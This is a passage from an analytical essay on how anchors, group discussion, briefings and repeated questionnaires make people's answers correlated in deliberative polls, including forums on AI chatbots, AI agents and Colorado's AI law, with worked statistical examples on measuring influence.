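People who start from the same number can give similar answers without knowing each other's. In the first experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard. Each student said whether they would buy each product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had reason to answer honestly. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Across the six products, the correlation between the digits and the offers ranged from 0.32 to 0.52.

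Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball and the better wine more than the cheaper one. They knew which item they preferred but not by how much. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness.

In later experiments, students heard a sample of an unpleasant noise and then named the payment they would require to listen to it. Those who first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. The difference persisted through nine rounds. The order of the questions also mattered. Students asked for $5.56 to hear a 300-second noise if they had already priced a 100-second one, but $3.65 if they had already priced a 600-second one. Both groups started from fairly similar prices and sensibly raised them for a longer noise or lowered them for a shorter one, so they priced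 the same noise differently.

These students had money at stake and no group to please, so they weren't merely complying. The anchor doesn't seem to have changed how unpleasant they found the noise, though. When they ranked it among other annoyances, such as just missing a bus, its position didn't depend on the anchor or the order of the questions.

Later researchers have had mixed success with such anchors. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect than the original. However, Ariely and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people said they would pay more for public goods when the opening question named a higher amount. Asking what people would pay for a public good is closer to asking about policy than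 asking what they would pay for a keyboard, and people may reasonably take an organiser's opening figure, unlike a social security number, as a hint about what is realistic.

A shared anchor makes strangers' answers more alike. Suppose three people think a county should stop using an AI system if its error rate exceeds 5%, 10% and 20% respectively, and each gives an answer weighted 70% to their own view and 30% to the organiser's opening figure. If that figure is 15%, they will answer 8%, 11.5% and 18.5%. If it is 1%, they will answer 3.8%, 7.3% and 14.3%. In both cases, their answers span 10.5 points instead of 15, and each moves towards the anchor.

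If the opening figures organisers might choose vary as much as people's own views, the correlation between two people's answers is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 0.16. By the earlier formula, a panel of any size would then be no more informative than about six people answering independently. The 30% weight on the anchor is a made-up figure, and with a weaker anchor the panel would lose far less information.

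Discussion doesn't necessarily weaken a shared anchor. Ariely and colleagues also had groups of six to eight students bid against each other for payment to hear the noise, and wrote every bid on a board. In seven of the eight groups, the bids drew closer together over nine rounds. But students were learning from people who had seen the same arbitrary number, and the groups that started with a 10-cent anchor did not converge with those that started with a dollar.

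The format of a question can be a common cause of people's judgments even when it contains no number. Ariely and colleagues mention a study in which people assessed two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a drink-driving conviction. People assessed the first candidate more favourably when they saw the two separately, but preferred the second when they saw them side by side. An organiser who asks the public about two AI policies also has to choose one of these formats, and all the participants will answer in it.

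Defaults can have a similar effect. Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Some people may accept a default to save effort and others because they take it as a recommendation, but the percentages don't show how many did so for each reason. If a panel receives a draft rule that stands unless members strike it out, they may keep it partly because they trust whoever wrote it.

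### How firm moral answers are

To tell whether influence changed people's answers, researchers need to know how often people change their answers for no apparent reason. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many elderly relatives depended on them. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice.

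Of the 82 people recruited, 52 gave enough answers to analyse. People made their usual choice about 99% of the time on three pairs of patients where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three contested pairs. Random answers would score near 50%, because a person's usual choice is whichever patient they chose more often. Allowing for differences between people, these figures mean that someone who answers a contested question twice will give the same answer about 80% of the time. Two different people would agree about half the time on the most evenly split pair.

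People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. They were less consistent when the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards, which Boerstler and colleagues estimated from their other choices. Someone who is indifferent between two patients could choose differently each time without changing her values.

In a panel of 50, about ten members might answer a contested yes-or-no question differently on a second questionnaire even if nothing happened in between. If they change independently, most of the switches cancel out and the panel's percentage barely moves. An organiser who counts switches as evidence of persuasion or conformity would include these too. A control group that answers both questionnaires without attending the event would show how many to expect.

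The kidney study involved a small American sample with nothing at stake. Views on how chatbots should behave may be more or less stable than choices between patients. Participants also heard no new arguments between sessions, so their consistency doesn't show what they would think after considering the question more fully.

A consistent answer isn't necessarily well founded, either. The students who priced the noise kept to their arbitrary starting points for nine rounds, and asking them again would have made their prices look like settled preferences. To detect anchoring, an organiser would have to give different people different starting numbers and compare their answers.

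## Small-group discussion in deliberative polls

In most of the experiments described so far, people could see each other's answers but couldn't discuss them. Participants in a deliberative poll spend up to a weekend discussing the issues in groups of about fifteen before they fill in their final questionnaires. Researchers have found that these discussions do little to make opinions more extreme or to pull everyone towards the views of the most privileged people in the room, as critics of group discussion expect. But judgments can lose their independence without either of these effects, and that is harder to detect.

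### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

In *Deliberative Trouble*, Sunstein (2000) argues that people who discuss an issue tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. Psychologists call this *group polarization*, although the group's members usually move closer together, around a position more extreme than their original average.

The first evidence came in 1961, when graduate students of management discussed how much risk to accept in various decisions. Twelve of the thirteen groups chose more risk than their members had chosen alone, and the members' private opinions also shifted toward risk. On some other questions, such as whether to get married, groups became more cautious. The direction of the shift depended on the group's initial leaning. In a later experiment, white Americans discussed whether white racism was to blame for the conditions black Americans faced.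 Afterward, those with more racial prejudice were less inclined to blame white racism than before, while those with less prejudice were more inclined to.

One of the two main explanations Sunstein reviews is *social comparison*. People may want to see themselves as bold and have others see them that way, but they can't tell what counts as bold until they hear where everyone else stands. Those who find they are less bold than average then become bolder. People who learned each other's positions on risk without discussing them shifted about half as far as people who talked. That fits social comparison, though they might also have treated the positions as evidence.

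The other explanation is a limited *argument pool*. Suppose there are five good arguments for a rule and five equally good ones against it. Eight supporters meet, and each knows two or three of the arguments in favour and one against. Together they may know all five in favour but only two against. After sharing them, each supporter has heard five arguments for the rule and two against, and so has good reason to support it more firmly.

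The eight answers in this example are correlated because they all depend on which arguments the group happened to hear. Eight opponents would have moved the other way for equally good reasons. Nobody is conforming in the usual sense, though. As Sunstein points out, conformity would move a group to its own average, not past it.

Much of the evidence for polarization comes from groups whose members already agreed. Friendship and a shared identity increase polarization. When experimenters put three people from one extreme together with three from the other, the group moved towards the middle. These groups moved most on obscure facts, such as how far below sea level the town of Sodom lay, and least on familiar controversies like capital punishment. But Sunstein notes that mock juries, whose members are diverse, also polarize when they set damages.

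He doesn't expect deliberative polls to polarize in the same way, because the participants don't vote as a group, a moderator keeps the discussion open, the groups are diverse, and everyone reads arguments for both sides. In a British poll on crime, the share who thought sending more offenders to prison was effective fell from 57% to 38%. In another poll, support for making divorce harder to get rose from a minority of 36% to a majority of 57%. Some answers did move further in their original direction. Support for more legal pressure on fathers to pay child support, for example, rose from 70% to 85%.

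These polls differ from the laboratory groups in all four ways, so they can't show which difference matters. Gronlund, Herne and Setala ran an experiment to test whether rules for good discussion can stop polarization even among people who agree. They surveyed people's opinions on immigration, selected those with permissive or restrictive views, and varied who sat with whom. Other researchers have cited their results as evidence that well-designed deliberation can keep groups from polarizing.

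### Three measures in 21 polls

*Deliberative Distortions*, by Luskin, Sood, James Fishkin and colleagues, is the largest test of these worries. It covers 21 polls held between 1994 and 2009, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. Eleven polls took place in the United States and five in Britain, and the topics ranged from crime and health care to the future of an airport. The unit of analysis is a *group-issue pair*, meaning one group's answers on one issue before and after the event. There were 2,601 pairs, about seven per group.

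Luskin and colleagues put every attitude on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. Let M₁ and M₂ be a group's average attitude before and after the event, and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations of its members' attitudes. The three measures are:

homogenization: H = s₁ − s₂

polarization: P = (M₂ − M₁) × S, where S is +1 if M₁ is above 0.5 and −1 if it is below

domination: D = (M₂ − M₁) × R, where R is +1 if the advantaged members' initial average is above M₁ and −1 if it is below

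H is positive if the members' attitudes become more alike. P is positive if the group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale, and D is positive if it moves towards the initial view of the advantaged members. Negative values mean the opposite. "Advantaged" means male, or above the poll's median in education or income, or all three.

Suppose a group's average falls from 0.60 to 0.55, its standard deviation falls from 0.25 to 0.23, and the men in the group started at 0.65. H is then 0.02, because the group has become slightly more homogeneous. P and D are both −0.05, because the group has moved towards the middle and away from the men's starting position.

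| Measure | Average | Share of pairs above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 0.000 | 48.5% |
| Domination by people with all three advantages | −0.015 | 46.6% |

Attitudes within groups converged somewhat more often than not, but only a little. In a group of twenty with a fairly typical spread of attitudes, one person moving from 0.2 to 0.3 and another from 1.0 to 0.9 would reduce the standard deviation by 0.015, which is more than the average reduction in these polls. Most pairs didn't polarize, and the average movement was towards the middle, by about as much as if four or five people in twenty had each moved 0.1 in that direction.

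This wasn't because people clung to their original answers. The average participant's attitude changed by 0.20, and the average attitude of a whole sample moved by about 0.09 per issue. Sunstein's general pattern doesn't hold for these groups, but the results don't apply to every kind of discussion. Luskin and colleagues expect more convergence where members have to reach a joint decision or reveal their positions along the way, as they may in a citizens' assembly. They also attribute the results partly to random sampling and random assignment, which keep the groups diverse.

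### Why small averages don't prove that people weighed the arguments

Luskin and colleagues go further and infer that participants were mostly weighing the merits of the arguments. They reason that social pressure would regularly produce all three feared changes, because people seek approval, avoid disagreement and listen more to those with status. Weighing the merits should instead move people closer to the attitudes they would hold after full consideration, in a direction that depends on what had distorted their views.

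Some everyday influences, such as one-sided media and social inequality, push attitudes towards the extremes, while others, such as inattention and ignorance, keep them near the middle. If the two kinds are about equally strong, correcting for them should widen the spread of attitudes about as often as it narrows it, and move averages towards the extremes about as often as towards the middle. The results roughly fit this pattern, but the researchers did not measure the balance between these influences, so it remains an assumption.

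Without it, the same results fit other explanations. Suppose everyday life has pushed a group's average 0.10 too far towards an extreme. Weighing the arguments would move the average 0.06 back towards the middle, but social pressure in the discussion moves it 0.04 outwards. The researcher sees only the net movement of 0.02 towards the middle, almost exactly the average in the 21 polls, and could easily conclude that social pressure hardly mattered.

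Copying doesn't have to favour an extreme or an advantaged group, either. If every group followed whoever spoke first, some groups' average opinions would rise and others would fall. A first speaker picked at random would, on average, hold the group's mean opinion, so P and D would both be near zero over many groups and the copying would show up only in H.

Even H can miss much of the conformity in a group. Suppose a group's answers have a standard deviation of 0.245 and everyone moves a fifth of the way towards the first speaker. That would reduce the standard deviation to 0.196. If members also change their answers for unrelated reasons of their own, and those changes have a standard deviation of 0.124, the final standard deviation is √(0.196² + 0.124²), or 0.232. H is then 0.013, the same as the average in the polls. Participants changed their attitudes by 0.20 on average, which is large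 enough to include both kinds of change. A rank correlation between first and second answers would show how much people's order had changed, but not the reasons for the change.

Random variation in people's answers can also look like moderation. Suppose a group's settled average is 0.50, but a few careless answers move it to 0.53 or 0.47 on the first questionnaire. If nobody changes their mind, the second questionnaire will probably give about 0.50, and P will be about −0.03 in either case. Discussion may therefore not have caused all of the slight moderation in the polls.

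None of the three measures was designed to detect an influence shared by all the groups. If a briefing raises every participant's attitude by 0.1, the spread within each group stays the same and H is zero. P is positive for groups that started above 0.5 and negative for those that started below, so its average across groups can be close to zero. The samples as a whole did move by about 0.09 per issue, which could reflect what people learned, how the organisers wrote the briefing, or both.

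Sunstein expects a balanced briefing to shrink large majorities, because the smaller side gets more of a hearing than it otherwise would. The slight movement towards the middle fits that prediction. This shift would usually be an improvement if the majority had never heard the other side's best arguments. But if the majority view was well founded, giving each side equal space could move people away from what they would think after full consideration.

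### What random assignment to groups identifies

A more direct test of dependence compares the groups with each other. If organisers assign people to groups at random, members of the same group should start out no more alike than members of different groups, apart from chance. If they are more alike afterwards than chance would explain, something that happened in the groups caused it.

Suppose a poll has 20 groups of 15 people, and attitudes within each group have a standard deviation of 0.25 both before and after the discussion. By chance, the group averages would have a standard deviation of 0.25/√15, or about 0.065. If the standard deviation of the group averages is 0.10 after the discussion, the extra variance between groups is 0.10² − 0.065², or about 0.0058. Dividing this by the total variance gives an intraclass correlation of 0.0058 / (0.0058 + 0.0625), or about 0.085. The 300 participants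 then provide about as much information as 137 independent ones, according to the earlier formula for the design effect. H is still zero, because the members of each group moved together without moving closer to one another.

This comparison detects the combined effect of everything that differed between the groups, such as a persuasive argument, a dominant speaker or a heavy-handed moderator. Random assignment also allows a narrower comparison, because some tables get more conservatives than others by chance. Nobody chose their tablemates, so a researcher can compare people with similar initial views at different tables and attribute systematic differences to the people they sat with. In everyday life, friends tend to share views already, so a similar comparison could not separate influence from choice of friends.

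The evaluators of the 2010 deliberation on the US federal budget used both kinds of comparison. The organisers had assigned people at random to 339 tables, usually of about ten. Before and after the event, participants rated six ways of reducing the deficit, including higher taxes on the rich and cuts to defence. The evaluators modelled each answer as a sum of three parts:

answer = general left–right position + view of the particular proposal + random error

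They counted a change as persuasion only if it affected one of the first two parts and depended on the other people at the table. Simply subtracting the first answer from the second could mistake careless answers for changes of mind, and this rule guards against that.

People at more conservative tables moved to the right relative to those at more liberal tables. The effect was large, and about the same for liberals, moderates and conservatives. Tablemates also changed their views of particular proposals together, in ways that their left–right positions didn't explain. Both results held when the evaluators applied the method to a 2007 event on health care in California. An organiser who treated these participants' opinions as independent would therefore have overestimated how much information they provided.

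The evaluators reject conformity as an explanation, because people completed the final survey in private and had no reason to please the others at their table. This is evidence against normative conformity, but not against informational conformity like Ruth's deference to the nurse. The evaluators also found that people who thought the discussion was informative tended to move towards solving the deficit, often against their own ideology. They may have learned something, but people who have just changed their minds also have a motive to call the discussion informative.

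The evaluators found no polarization either, but they tested for a particular form of it. They checked whether conservatives at conservative tables became more conservative, and liberals at liberal tables more liberal, beyond the general effect of sitting there. Neither group did. The general effect still pushed conservative and liberal tables apart, compared with where their members would otherwise have ended up, which is a milder version of what Sunstein describes.

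Deliberative polls have produced less evidence of such effects. *Does Discussion Group Composition Affect Policy Preferences* (Farrar, Green and colleagues, 2009) describes three randomised experiments within polls held in 2004 and 2005. *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, a summary by the randomised-trials research network J-PAL, reports that a group's ideological and demographic make-up had little effect on its members' later opinions. It also reports no effect from group size, active moderation or publicising each person's survey answers. The last result is surprising because people in laboratory experiments respond strongly to seeing others' answers.

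J-PAL concludes that deliberation doesn't necessarily lead to conformity, but the experiments couldn't isolate which features of the events prevented it. Participants in the budget event may have had more reason to accommodate each other, because the event asked them to set priorities for a common goal, while a deliberative poll asks people only for their individual opinions. The budget event's evaluation also separated changes of mind from random error, which may have helped detect an effect that a simpler analysis would miss.

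Finding no effect of group composition doesn't rule out other influences within a group. If each group followed its first speaker, whatever the other members initially thought, the groups' initial averages might predict little about how opinions changed, but the final answers within each group would still be correlated.

### Separating the discussion from the briefing

Comparing groups can't reveal the effect of a briefing that everyone has read. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues partly avoided this problem by varying the order in which groups discussed two topics. In March 2002, 133 people from the New Haven area of Connecticut spent a weekend discussing whether to expand the local airport's passenger service and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. All had received briefing materials on both topics.

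The researchers assigned eight groups to discuss the airport first and eight to discuss revenue sharing first. Everyone answered a questionnaire by telephone at recruitment, then again after the first session and at the end of the weekend. By the second questionnaire, all the participants had received the invitation and the briefing and had time to talk to friends. On each issue, the half that had not yet formally discussed it served as the control group.

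J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* reports that participants who had discussed revenue sharing changed their opinions dramatically, while the others' opinions didn't change. So the briefing at home did little by itself, at least to the group's average opinion. The session on the airport had a smaller effect. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already heard most of the arguments about the airport. The region's most popular daily newspaper had published 74 articles about it in the previous year but had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. Other deliberative polls have also produced larger changes on less prominent issues, but issues can differ in many ways besides press coverage.

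A poll adds most for an organiser when the issue is unfamiliar, which is also when its results depend most on what happens at the event. Each New Haven session combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts, so the design doesn't show which of them produced the shift on revenue sharing. If one persuasive expert caused it, all eight groups would have moved together. The briefing may also have contributed, even though the change came after discussion, because people may have used it for the first time when they had to argue.

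Discussion also affected how people ordered the options. For revenue sharing, the options were local control, voluntary sharing, sharing with state encouragement and compulsory sharing. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options can be arranged in a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. In the order above, someone who ranks compulsory sharing first and local control second doesn't fit. Farrar and colleagues measured how close a sample came to this pattern by the largest share of people whose rankings fit the same line.

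That share tended to rise with discussion, particularly on revenue sharing. Two people at opposite ends of the line fit the pattern equally well, so a group can come to order the options along the same line without agreeing on which is best. A shared ordering makes it less likely that majorities will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But it is also a common influence on people's judgments. If the briefing had presented revenue sharing as a choice between rich and poor towns instead of between degrees of state control, people might have ordered the options differently.

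### Discussion against thinking alone

Some of the benefits of a deliberative poll may not require discussion. The philosopher Robert Goodin has argued that the most important part of deliberation happens in people's heads, and that talking mainly serves to start it. In a citizens' jury that he studied with Simon Niemeyer, attitudes changed most before the formal deliberation began. However, that study had no control group, and its findings suggest the opposite of the New Haven result on revenue sharing.

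In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues compared group discussion with individual study. In 2017, they recruited constituents of two US senators to consider immigration reform and randomly assigned them to three conditions. In the first, people joined moderated text discussions of 45 minutes to an hour, in groups of two to nine. In the second, they worked alone through the same videos, policy options and trade-offs, in a survey that made it hard to skip ahead. In the third, they had the same materials but could easily skip them. The analysis covers 402 people, 198 of whom had taken part in discussions.

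The researchers asked 41 questions about people's experience of the session, knowledge, emotions and trust in government, and scored the answers from 0 to 100. Compared with the third condition, thinking alone raised scores by an average of 3.3 points and discussion by 5.8. People who had talked were more satisfied with the session and more likely to believe they had changed their minds. Factual knowledge rose 7 points with thinking alone and 4 with discussion, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

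Some of these differences could also reflect who completed the study. People in the discussion condition had to turn up at a set time, and 32 of those who attended never filled in the final survey. Minozzi and colleagues weighted the answers so that the groups matched on characteristics such as age, education and political interest, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured.

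Their results support letting people talk, but don't show whether talking made people's judgments less independent. The outcomes included whether participants thought they had changed their minds, but not which immigration policies they ended up supporting. People can also misjudge how much others influenced them, as Asch's students did.

Researchers could help answer the question by comparing people's policy choices across the same three conditions. Suppose 60% of those who think alone support a rule, compared with 75% of those who discuss it. If the samples are equivalent and the materials are the same, the 15-point gap is the effect of discussion. If support also varies between discussion groups by more than chance would allow, the discussion has made the answers correlated. Any slant in the videos would still be present in both conditions.

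## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies on AI

Meta's first two community forums partly allow such a comparison, because each had a control group that answered both questionnaires without attending. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the answers. The 2022 forum asked people in 32 countries how to deal with bullying and harassment in the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). The 2023 forum was the one on AI chatbots, with participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Attendees and controls rated proposals from 0 to 10. The controls received no briefing and heard no experts, so the comparison measures the effect of the event as a whole.

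### Who changed places

Researchers usually describe the effect of deliberation by the change in a group's average and spread. Goyal and colleagues point out that these figures leave out who moved where. A group can become less divided because everyone shifts a little towards the middle, or because some supporters and sceptics trade places. They tell the two apart with *Kendall's tau*, a rank correlation between first and second answers. To calculate it, take every possible pair of people and check whether the one who gave the higher answer the first time also did so the second time:

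tau = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that reverse it) / all pairs

Here are two ways in which four people who start at 2, 4, 6 and 8 could end up closer together:

| Person | First answer | After an even squeeze | After a reshuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Ben | 4 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Cleo | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Dev | 8 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

In both cases the average stays at 5 and the variance falls by 75%. After the squeeze, all six pairs keep their original order, so tau is 1. After the reshuffle, Ana is still below the other three, but the order of Ben, Cleo and Dev is reversed. Three pairs keep their order and three switch, so tau is 0.

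Goyal and colleagues calculated tau and the change in variance for each of the 71 questions in 2022 and the 44 in 2023:

| Measure | 2022 deliberators | 2022 controls | 2023 deliberators | 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median tau | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |

Tau was lower for deliberators than for controls on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of the 44 in 2023, but the difference was small. The share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + tau)/2. For the median question in 2023, that share was about 69% among controls, who answered twice without deliberating, and about 66% among deliberators, so a weekend of deliberation reordered about three more pairs in every hundred. These figures include pairs who tied on one of the questionnaires, whose order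 the researchers assigned at random.

People with extreme first answers also moved back towards the average slightly more if they had deliberated, but this adds less to the evidence than it seems to. Goyal and colleagues measure this "softening" as the correlation between people's first answers and the changes in their answers, with the sign reversed. If the spread of answers stays the same, this equals √((1 − r)/2), where r is the correlation between first and second answers. Anything that makes second answers harder to predict from first ones therefore raises the measure and lowers tau. People who answered at random both times would score 0.71. The median was 0.56 for deliberators in 2023 and 0.53 for controls.

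### What answering twice does

The control group's answers drew closer together on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 98% in 2023, although nobody had briefed them or brought them together for discussion. Survey researchers call the effect of an earlier survey on later answers *panel conditioning*. People may think a question over after first seeing it, or answer more carefully the second time.

An organiser without a control group would attribute this convergence to the event, and could even get the direction of the event's effect wrong. In 2022 the deliberators' variance fell by 4.0% on the median question, which looks like a slight move towards consensus, but the controls' variance fell further. Goyal and colleagues compared the two groups question by question and found a median difference of 4 percentage points, so deliberators ended up more divided than they probably would have been after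 answering twice at home.

In 2023 the event did seem to bring opinions closer together. Variance fell by more than 10% on 45% of the questions among deliberators, compared with 14% of the questions among controls. But the median difference between the two groups on the same question was only 1.7 points, a small part of the 9.3% fall that a study without controls would have reported. In both forums, the change in variance differed much more from question to question among deliberators than among controls. Deliberators converged on some topics and diverged on others, while controls nearly always converged a little.

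Panel conditioning may also explain some of the slight convergence in the 21 deliberative polls that Luskin and his co-authors studied. A 5.8% fall in variance would reduce a standard deviation of 0.25 by about 0.007, roughly half the average reduction they found within groups.

The control groups also have a weakness. Organisers assigned people to the two conditions at random, but Chang and colleagues report that only 39% of those invited to the 2023 forum took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. Of the invitees, only attendees received that survey. The comparison is therefore between people willing to spend a weekend at the forum and people willing to fill in another questionnaire. If attendees are more open to changing their minds, they might have changed position more often whatever happened at the event.

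### Two rooms are enough to break the inference

Goyal and colleagues suggest that an even drift towards the middle is consistent with conformity, whereas a reshuffle may mean that people reconsidered the issue itself. On that reading, the lower tau among deliberators is evidence against conformity. This reasoning holds for a single room where everyone moves the same proportion of the way to the average, but not for an event with many rooms.

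Suppose one room has people at 2 and 8, and another has people at 4 and 10. If each pair splits the difference without giving reasons, the first room ends at 5 and the second at 7. The person who started at 8 is now below the person who started at 4, although they never met. Of the six possible pairs across both rooms, three keep their order, one reverses it, and the two pairs of roommates end up tied. The researchers break such ties with a small random number, so each tied pair counts as reversed half the time. Tau averages (3 − 1)/6, or 0.33, even though everyone only conformed.

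The example doesn't depend on the ties. If the people in the first room end at 4.5 and 5.5 and those in the second at 6.5 and 7.5, everyone keeps their rank within their own room, but tau across the four people is still only 0.67.

Copying a first speaker would produce an even more misleading result. If everyone in rooms of ten adopted the first speaker's answer, tau across a large event would drop close to zero, because most people's final answers would be unrelated to their initial ones. The variance across the event would barely change, because the first speakers' opinions would be about as spread out as everyone else's. An analyst would see people changing positions without converging overall and might conclude that they had thought hard, when nine in ten had copied the first speaker.

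Goyal and colleagues calculate tau across all the deliberators in an event, including those from different countries, rather than within rooms. Chang and colleagues, however, write that the 2023 forum "should be seen as four independent deliberations". Participants met only people from their own country. If Brazilians came to support a proposal more and Germans less, many Brazilians would overtake Germans in the ranking even if the order within each country stayed the same.

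Persuasion can also leave tau at 1, because an argument or a slanted briefing that moves everyone up two points doesn't change their order. A high tau therefore doesn't prove conformity, nor does a low one prove independent thought.

Tau also leaves out people who answered "no opinion" on either questionnaire. In 2023 the share of such answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among deliberators and barely changed among controls. Tau therefore misses people who form their first opinion during a discussion, who may be especially likely to take it from others in the room.

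The comparison does support the conclusion that attending changed people's relative positions a little more than answering twice did. Finding out whether people in the same room moved together would require comparing the rooms, as evaluators did for the US budget deliberation.

### What people who stayed silent took from the room

Goyal and colleagues did compare discussion rooms at a third event, *Shaping Our Future*, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and universities. It had 617 participants and no control group. One session covered political reforms, such as electing the president by national popular vote, and the other covered climate and economic reforms, including a wealth tax and cash grants of $1,000 a month. The platform placed people in rooms at random and recorded what they said.

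The researchers used two OpenAI language models to rate 6,232 statements on whether the speaker opposed or supported the proposal (0 to 2), whether the statement contained examples or anecdotes (1 to 5), and whether it introduced new ideas (1 to 5). For each of 460 pairs of a room and a proposal, they compared the average ratings with the change in the room's average opinion, controlling for the room's initial opinion, the number of statements and the proposal.

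Participants' opinions moved further in favour in rooms where people voiced more support. Each additional point of average support went with an additional 1.6 points of opinion change on the 0–10 scale. Opinions in a room whose speakers averaged halfway between neutral and supportive would be expected to move 0.8 points further in favour than those in a neutral room.

That alone would not show influence, because the briefing may have changed speakers' minds before they voiced support. So Goyal and colleagues looked separately at people who said nothing about a proposal, on average 28% of those in the room. The silent participants' opinions also moved with what they heard, by 1.2 points for each point of support. The researchers warn that the study is observational and can't establish causes, but the briefing is a poor explanation for this result. Rooms were filled at random, so one person's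 private reaction to a briefing shouldn't predict what strangers in their room went on to say. The silent participants' final answers seem to have depended on which room they were assigned to, which makes answers from the same room correlated.

The amount of information lost depends on how much the rooms differed. Suppose, for illustration, that average support had a standard deviation of 0.3 between rooms, and that opinions had a spread of 3 points within rooms. The resulting shifts in opinion would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, and the intraclass correlation would be about 0.025. With rooms of ten, the 617 participants would then provide about as much information as 500 independent ones, so a clear influence within small rooms need not ruin a large sample.

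Both persuasion and deference would produce this link between voiced support and silent people's opinions. Average support in a room rises when speakers favour a proposal, whether they make a good case or simply outnumber the other side. Opinions followed voiced support more closely where statements contained more examples and anecdotes. This slightly favours persuasion, because simply deferring to the majority wouldn't depend on examples. Among silent participants, the expected shift per point of support was 2.1 points in a room rated one point above average for examples and anecdotes, compared with 1.2 in an average room. But the rating doesn't measure whether a reason was good, and one moving story about a relative can sway a room more than it should.

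New ideas had no detectable effect of this kind. Goyal and colleagues conclude that organisers should encourage people to justify their views rather than focus on adding information, but the estimate for new ideas is too imprecise to show which matters more. The ratings are also rough. Four graduate students classified 40 statements as supportive, neutral or opposed, and all four agreed on only 15. The language model generally matched the students' consensus at least as well as an individual student did, so averages over a whole discussion are more trustworthy than single labels.

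### Three recent consultations

Reports of agreement from more recent events usually come with much less evidence about how people reached it:

| Event | Private answers | Control group | Published spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll on Colorado's AI law, October 2025 | Questionnaires, as in any deliberative poll | 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado | Not in the organiser's summary |
| Industry forum on AI agents, November 2025 | Questionnaires, as in any deliberative poll | Not mentioned in the organisers' summaries | Not in the organisers' summaries |
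| Snohomish County assembly, spring 2026 | Anonymous final vote, with no earlier private questionnaire reported | None reported | Percentage in favour of each recommendation |

The Colorado poll has the best design of the three for showing whether an event changed opinions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from the state's law on predictive algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. The lab compared both samples with control groups.

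Any claim about Coloradans in particular rests on few people, though. If half of the 52 back a proposal, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points assuming independent answers, or about 16 if they sat in groups of ten with an intraclass correlation of 0.05. The margin for the 67 controls is 12 points. The policy has also changed, so support for the original proposals may not carry over to the current law. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the replacement bill.

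The forum on AI agents included 503 people from the United States and India. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that they became more open to these uses if an agent had to get approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants in both countries preferred agents to ask about their culture rather than infer it from their location or language.

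Agreement between two countries is better evidence than agreement in one, because Americans and Indians had little opportunity to copy each other. But they took part in the same programme. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some of them also answered participants' questions as experts. Outside checking should reduce the risk of a slanted briefing, but if the reviewers overlooked a drawback, the experts may well have too, and participants in both countries would have missed it. Without figures for a control group, readers also can't tell how much of any change came from the forum and how much from answering the questions twice.

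Even a detailed report can leave these questions open. In November 2025, Meta and the same lab also asked 319 Americans about AI glasses that can record their surroundings. The resulting report (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026) gives average ratings and the shares for and against each proposal, but no standard deviations. A control group completed both surveys, but the report compares its answers with the participants' only for the survey before the event.

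The proposal that users should control when their glasses record gained the most agreement, with support rising from 72.5% to 85.5%. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 10.0% to 1.9%, and the share opposed fell from 8.5% to 3.4%. The drop in "no opinion" answers matches about 8 of the 13 points gained, and the drop in opposition matches about 5. These totals don't show which individuals moved, but they fit people forming an opinion at least as well as they fit people changing one. In the event's evaluation, 20% agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

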